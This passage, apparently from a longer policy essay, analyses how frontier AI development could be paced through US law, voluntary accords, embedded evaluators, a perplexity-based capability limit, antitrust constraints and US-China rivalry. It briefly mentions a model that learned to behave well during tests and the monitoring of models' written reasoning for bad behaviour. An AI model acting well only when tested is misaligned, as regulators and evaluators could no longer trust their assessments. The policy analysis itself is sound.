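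Such a law would do well on all four tests if regulators had enough staff and the power to block. Congress has not passed one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Democrats' victories in the midterm elections could lead to another attempt to pass one, but Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

### Who benefits from regulation, and who controls the regulator

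Critics suspect that the largest companies want rules that keep out competitors, a form of regulatory capture. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules.

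An exemption for small companies only partly addresses this. Suppose the rules cost each covered company $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, but 10% for a challenger that has just reached $500 million. The challenger would bear this cost just as it was becoming a serious competitor.

The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It most sets back the company whose new model is best at research, usually a market leader, and gives weaker rivals time to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its position would probably ask for expensive paperwork instead.

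Regulators can also make mistakes. Amodei concedes in his June essay that they often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that people often can't foresee a technology's effects early enough to manage them easily. An agency might block a model that would have sped up cancer research, or approve one that had learned to behave well during tests. An agency would probably err towards caution more than a company would, because people would blame it for a disaster but rarely notice a delayed cure.

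Political misuse worries some critics more. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei's essay has pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The Pentagon dispute shows the concern is reasonable. A judge found that officials had punished Anthropic to make an example of it, and a government that could also block training runs could make a much stronger threat. Amodei's June proposal limited the power to four specified risks and called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Both ideas are sensible, but the protection would need specific safeguards, such as published reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

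thezvi has the opposite worry, that the rules would be too weak. He supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that a company couldn't game if it wanted to. He also thinks required tests and audits could lack teeth.

A national law doesn't bind foreign companies that stay out of the country's market. Amodei accepted in his September essay that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they slowed down by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. This is a strong objection to a long halt but a much weaker one to the waiting period. Even if every new model doubled the speed of research, four 45-day delays would add up to about six months, slightly less than the average American lead of seven months.

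### What the companies have agreed so far

In July 2026, senior employees from several leading laboratories signed a public statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The statement is evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure that the models predict, but the signatories couldn't commit their employers to anything.

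In an early September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three state laws urged the laboratories to work together to eliminate the risk of catastrophe. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Within nine hours, Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Nobody named a speed, a date or a penalty, so if this was an agreement, it would be hard to say what would break it.

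Embedded evaluators were the most concrete result. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), they would have offices, badges and company laptops so that they could see whether a company followed the practices it described. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The arrangement can greatly improve detection. In the earlier two-firm game, catching three in four breaches instead of one in four would cut the fine needed from 8 to about 2.7.

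But the evaluators cannot impose a fine or stop a training run, and a company that invites them can ask them to leave. A law could require the full access that companies have so far withheld, and protect the companies' trade secrets by making evaluators liable for leaks.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which extended the idea of outside scrutiny to more of the industry. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord does fairly well at including rivals, since the signatories include Meta and xAI, whose safety promises had been weaker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The record of the earlier White House commitments suggests that companies will mostly do the parts that are cheap and easy to publish.

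OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more ambitious proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on a common limit on their models' capabilities, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. One example is developing an alternative to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Altman supported the proposal.

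The limit would depend partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives the logarithms of the perplexities OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code, 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks unknown new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he isn't proposing that as the limit.

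Perplexity has an advantage over most thresholds in safety frameworks because a company can measure it during pretraining and often predict it beforehand. A rule such as "never train below this perplexity" would ban a specific act without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of catastrophe. But a model's perplexity depends on the text used to test it, so an outside body would need to hold a common test that companies had not trained on. Later training can also make a model much more dangerous without changing the perplexity recorded during pretraining. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

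His proposal would do well at binding rivals and making breaches visible if companies adopted it, but so far they have not agreed on the test, the first limit or any penalty.

### How far rivals may agree to wait

Antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge them in two ways. A bare agreement to fix prices or limit output is illegal *per se*, so the court doesn't consider whether it did any good. If the restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the *rule of reason* and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

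If four companies promised each other to stop training for three months, a court could treat the promise as a limit on output. Their legal risk would be much lower if they tested one another's models and shared the results, but each decided for itself when to release. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar line. Companies can probably share information about attacks, model weaknesses and incidents, as they already do in cybersecurity, but discussing release dates, training investment and the pace of development is legally riskier.

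A sincere concern for safety may not protect AI developers who agree on shared limits from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. The precedent is awkward for AI developers because they would also be arguing that competition makes their product dangerous.

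Lawyers disagree about how much room competition law leaves for safety agreements between AI companies. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as part of a wider collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, and should have emphasised joint safety protocols, with later releases only a consequence. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, which reports both opinions, also describes a European case in which carmakers were fined about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean their exhaust beyond the legal requirement. Competition law can therefore also punish rivals for agreeing to do less for safety.

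Six days after Amodei's September essay, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google. They claim that the executives' public endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement that made the subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes the case as a test of when safety cooperation becomes a restriction on innovation. Social media posts are weak evidence of an agreement, but successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so company lawyers will take even a weak case seriously.

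Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin, and its chief lobbyist said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

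Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted government guidance. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* found that nothing had replaced them by July 2026. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. The division can also review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it intends to sue. Such a review would be the easiest way to find out whether a pause tied to a shared safety test is acceptable, but subscribers could still sue.

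Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreement to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold among the useful forms of cooperation, and argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can deter companies from trying. According to game theory, an agreement is most useful when a firm would gain more by racing alone than by joint restraint. The firm then does best with a binding promise to hold back if its rival does. The law is least helpful in this case, because an exchange of such promises between competitors is also what most resembles an illegal agreement.

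Legislation avoids this problem. Companies can legally lobby together for a law that makes them all wait, and obeying it isn't a conspiracy. A government that wants restraint but won't legislate could at least give companies written permission for a specified pause, with an end date and an outside body to check it.

### The same race between countries

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. A reporting channel can stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who meet regularly may find it easier to negotiate later. But neither measure requires either country to hold back a model.

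Amodei has suggested several levels of agreement between rival states. The most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be even harder. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each country with enough to deter an attack.

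Verification would be harder than it was for missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, and satellites can find a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts. But the same chips can train a model, serve customers or carry out automated research, and these uses look much alike from outside. Inspectors would need access to the models to check a capability threshold, and records of what each model had worked on to check a 60-day wait. American companies already limit what evaluators from their own country can see, so neither government is likely to welcome inspectors from the other.

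A national law can hold five American companies to the same limits, but the United States would still be competing with China. If China continues while the United States slows down, American officials will hear the argument that company executives hear now, that restraint helps a less careful rival. No court can fine a country that breaks its commitments, and either government can repeal its own law.

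The stricter a rule is, the faster it uses up a lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and China keeps its current pace. An American rule that slowed progress by 10% would use up 1.2 months of the lead each year, so the lead would last nearly six years. If the rule halved the pace, the lead would be gone in 14 months. China might also slow down, since its developers learn from American models, but a stolen American model could close the gap immediately. On these figures, mild rules that begin early are better than a long halt that begins late.

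If the US lead over China is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the United States could delay by only about four months before falling behind. Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. These restrictions could lengthen the lead and allow more time for safety work, but they might also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

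Congress could set a strict legal limit and let an agency relax it if a Chinese developer came close to the same capability without comparable safeguards. This would resemble the exception for rivals that Anthropic adopted in 2024, and it would have the same weakness if almost any Chinese progress were enough to trigger it. The main improvement is that an agency would decide instead of a company with sales at stake, though the agency would still be part of a government that wants to beat China.
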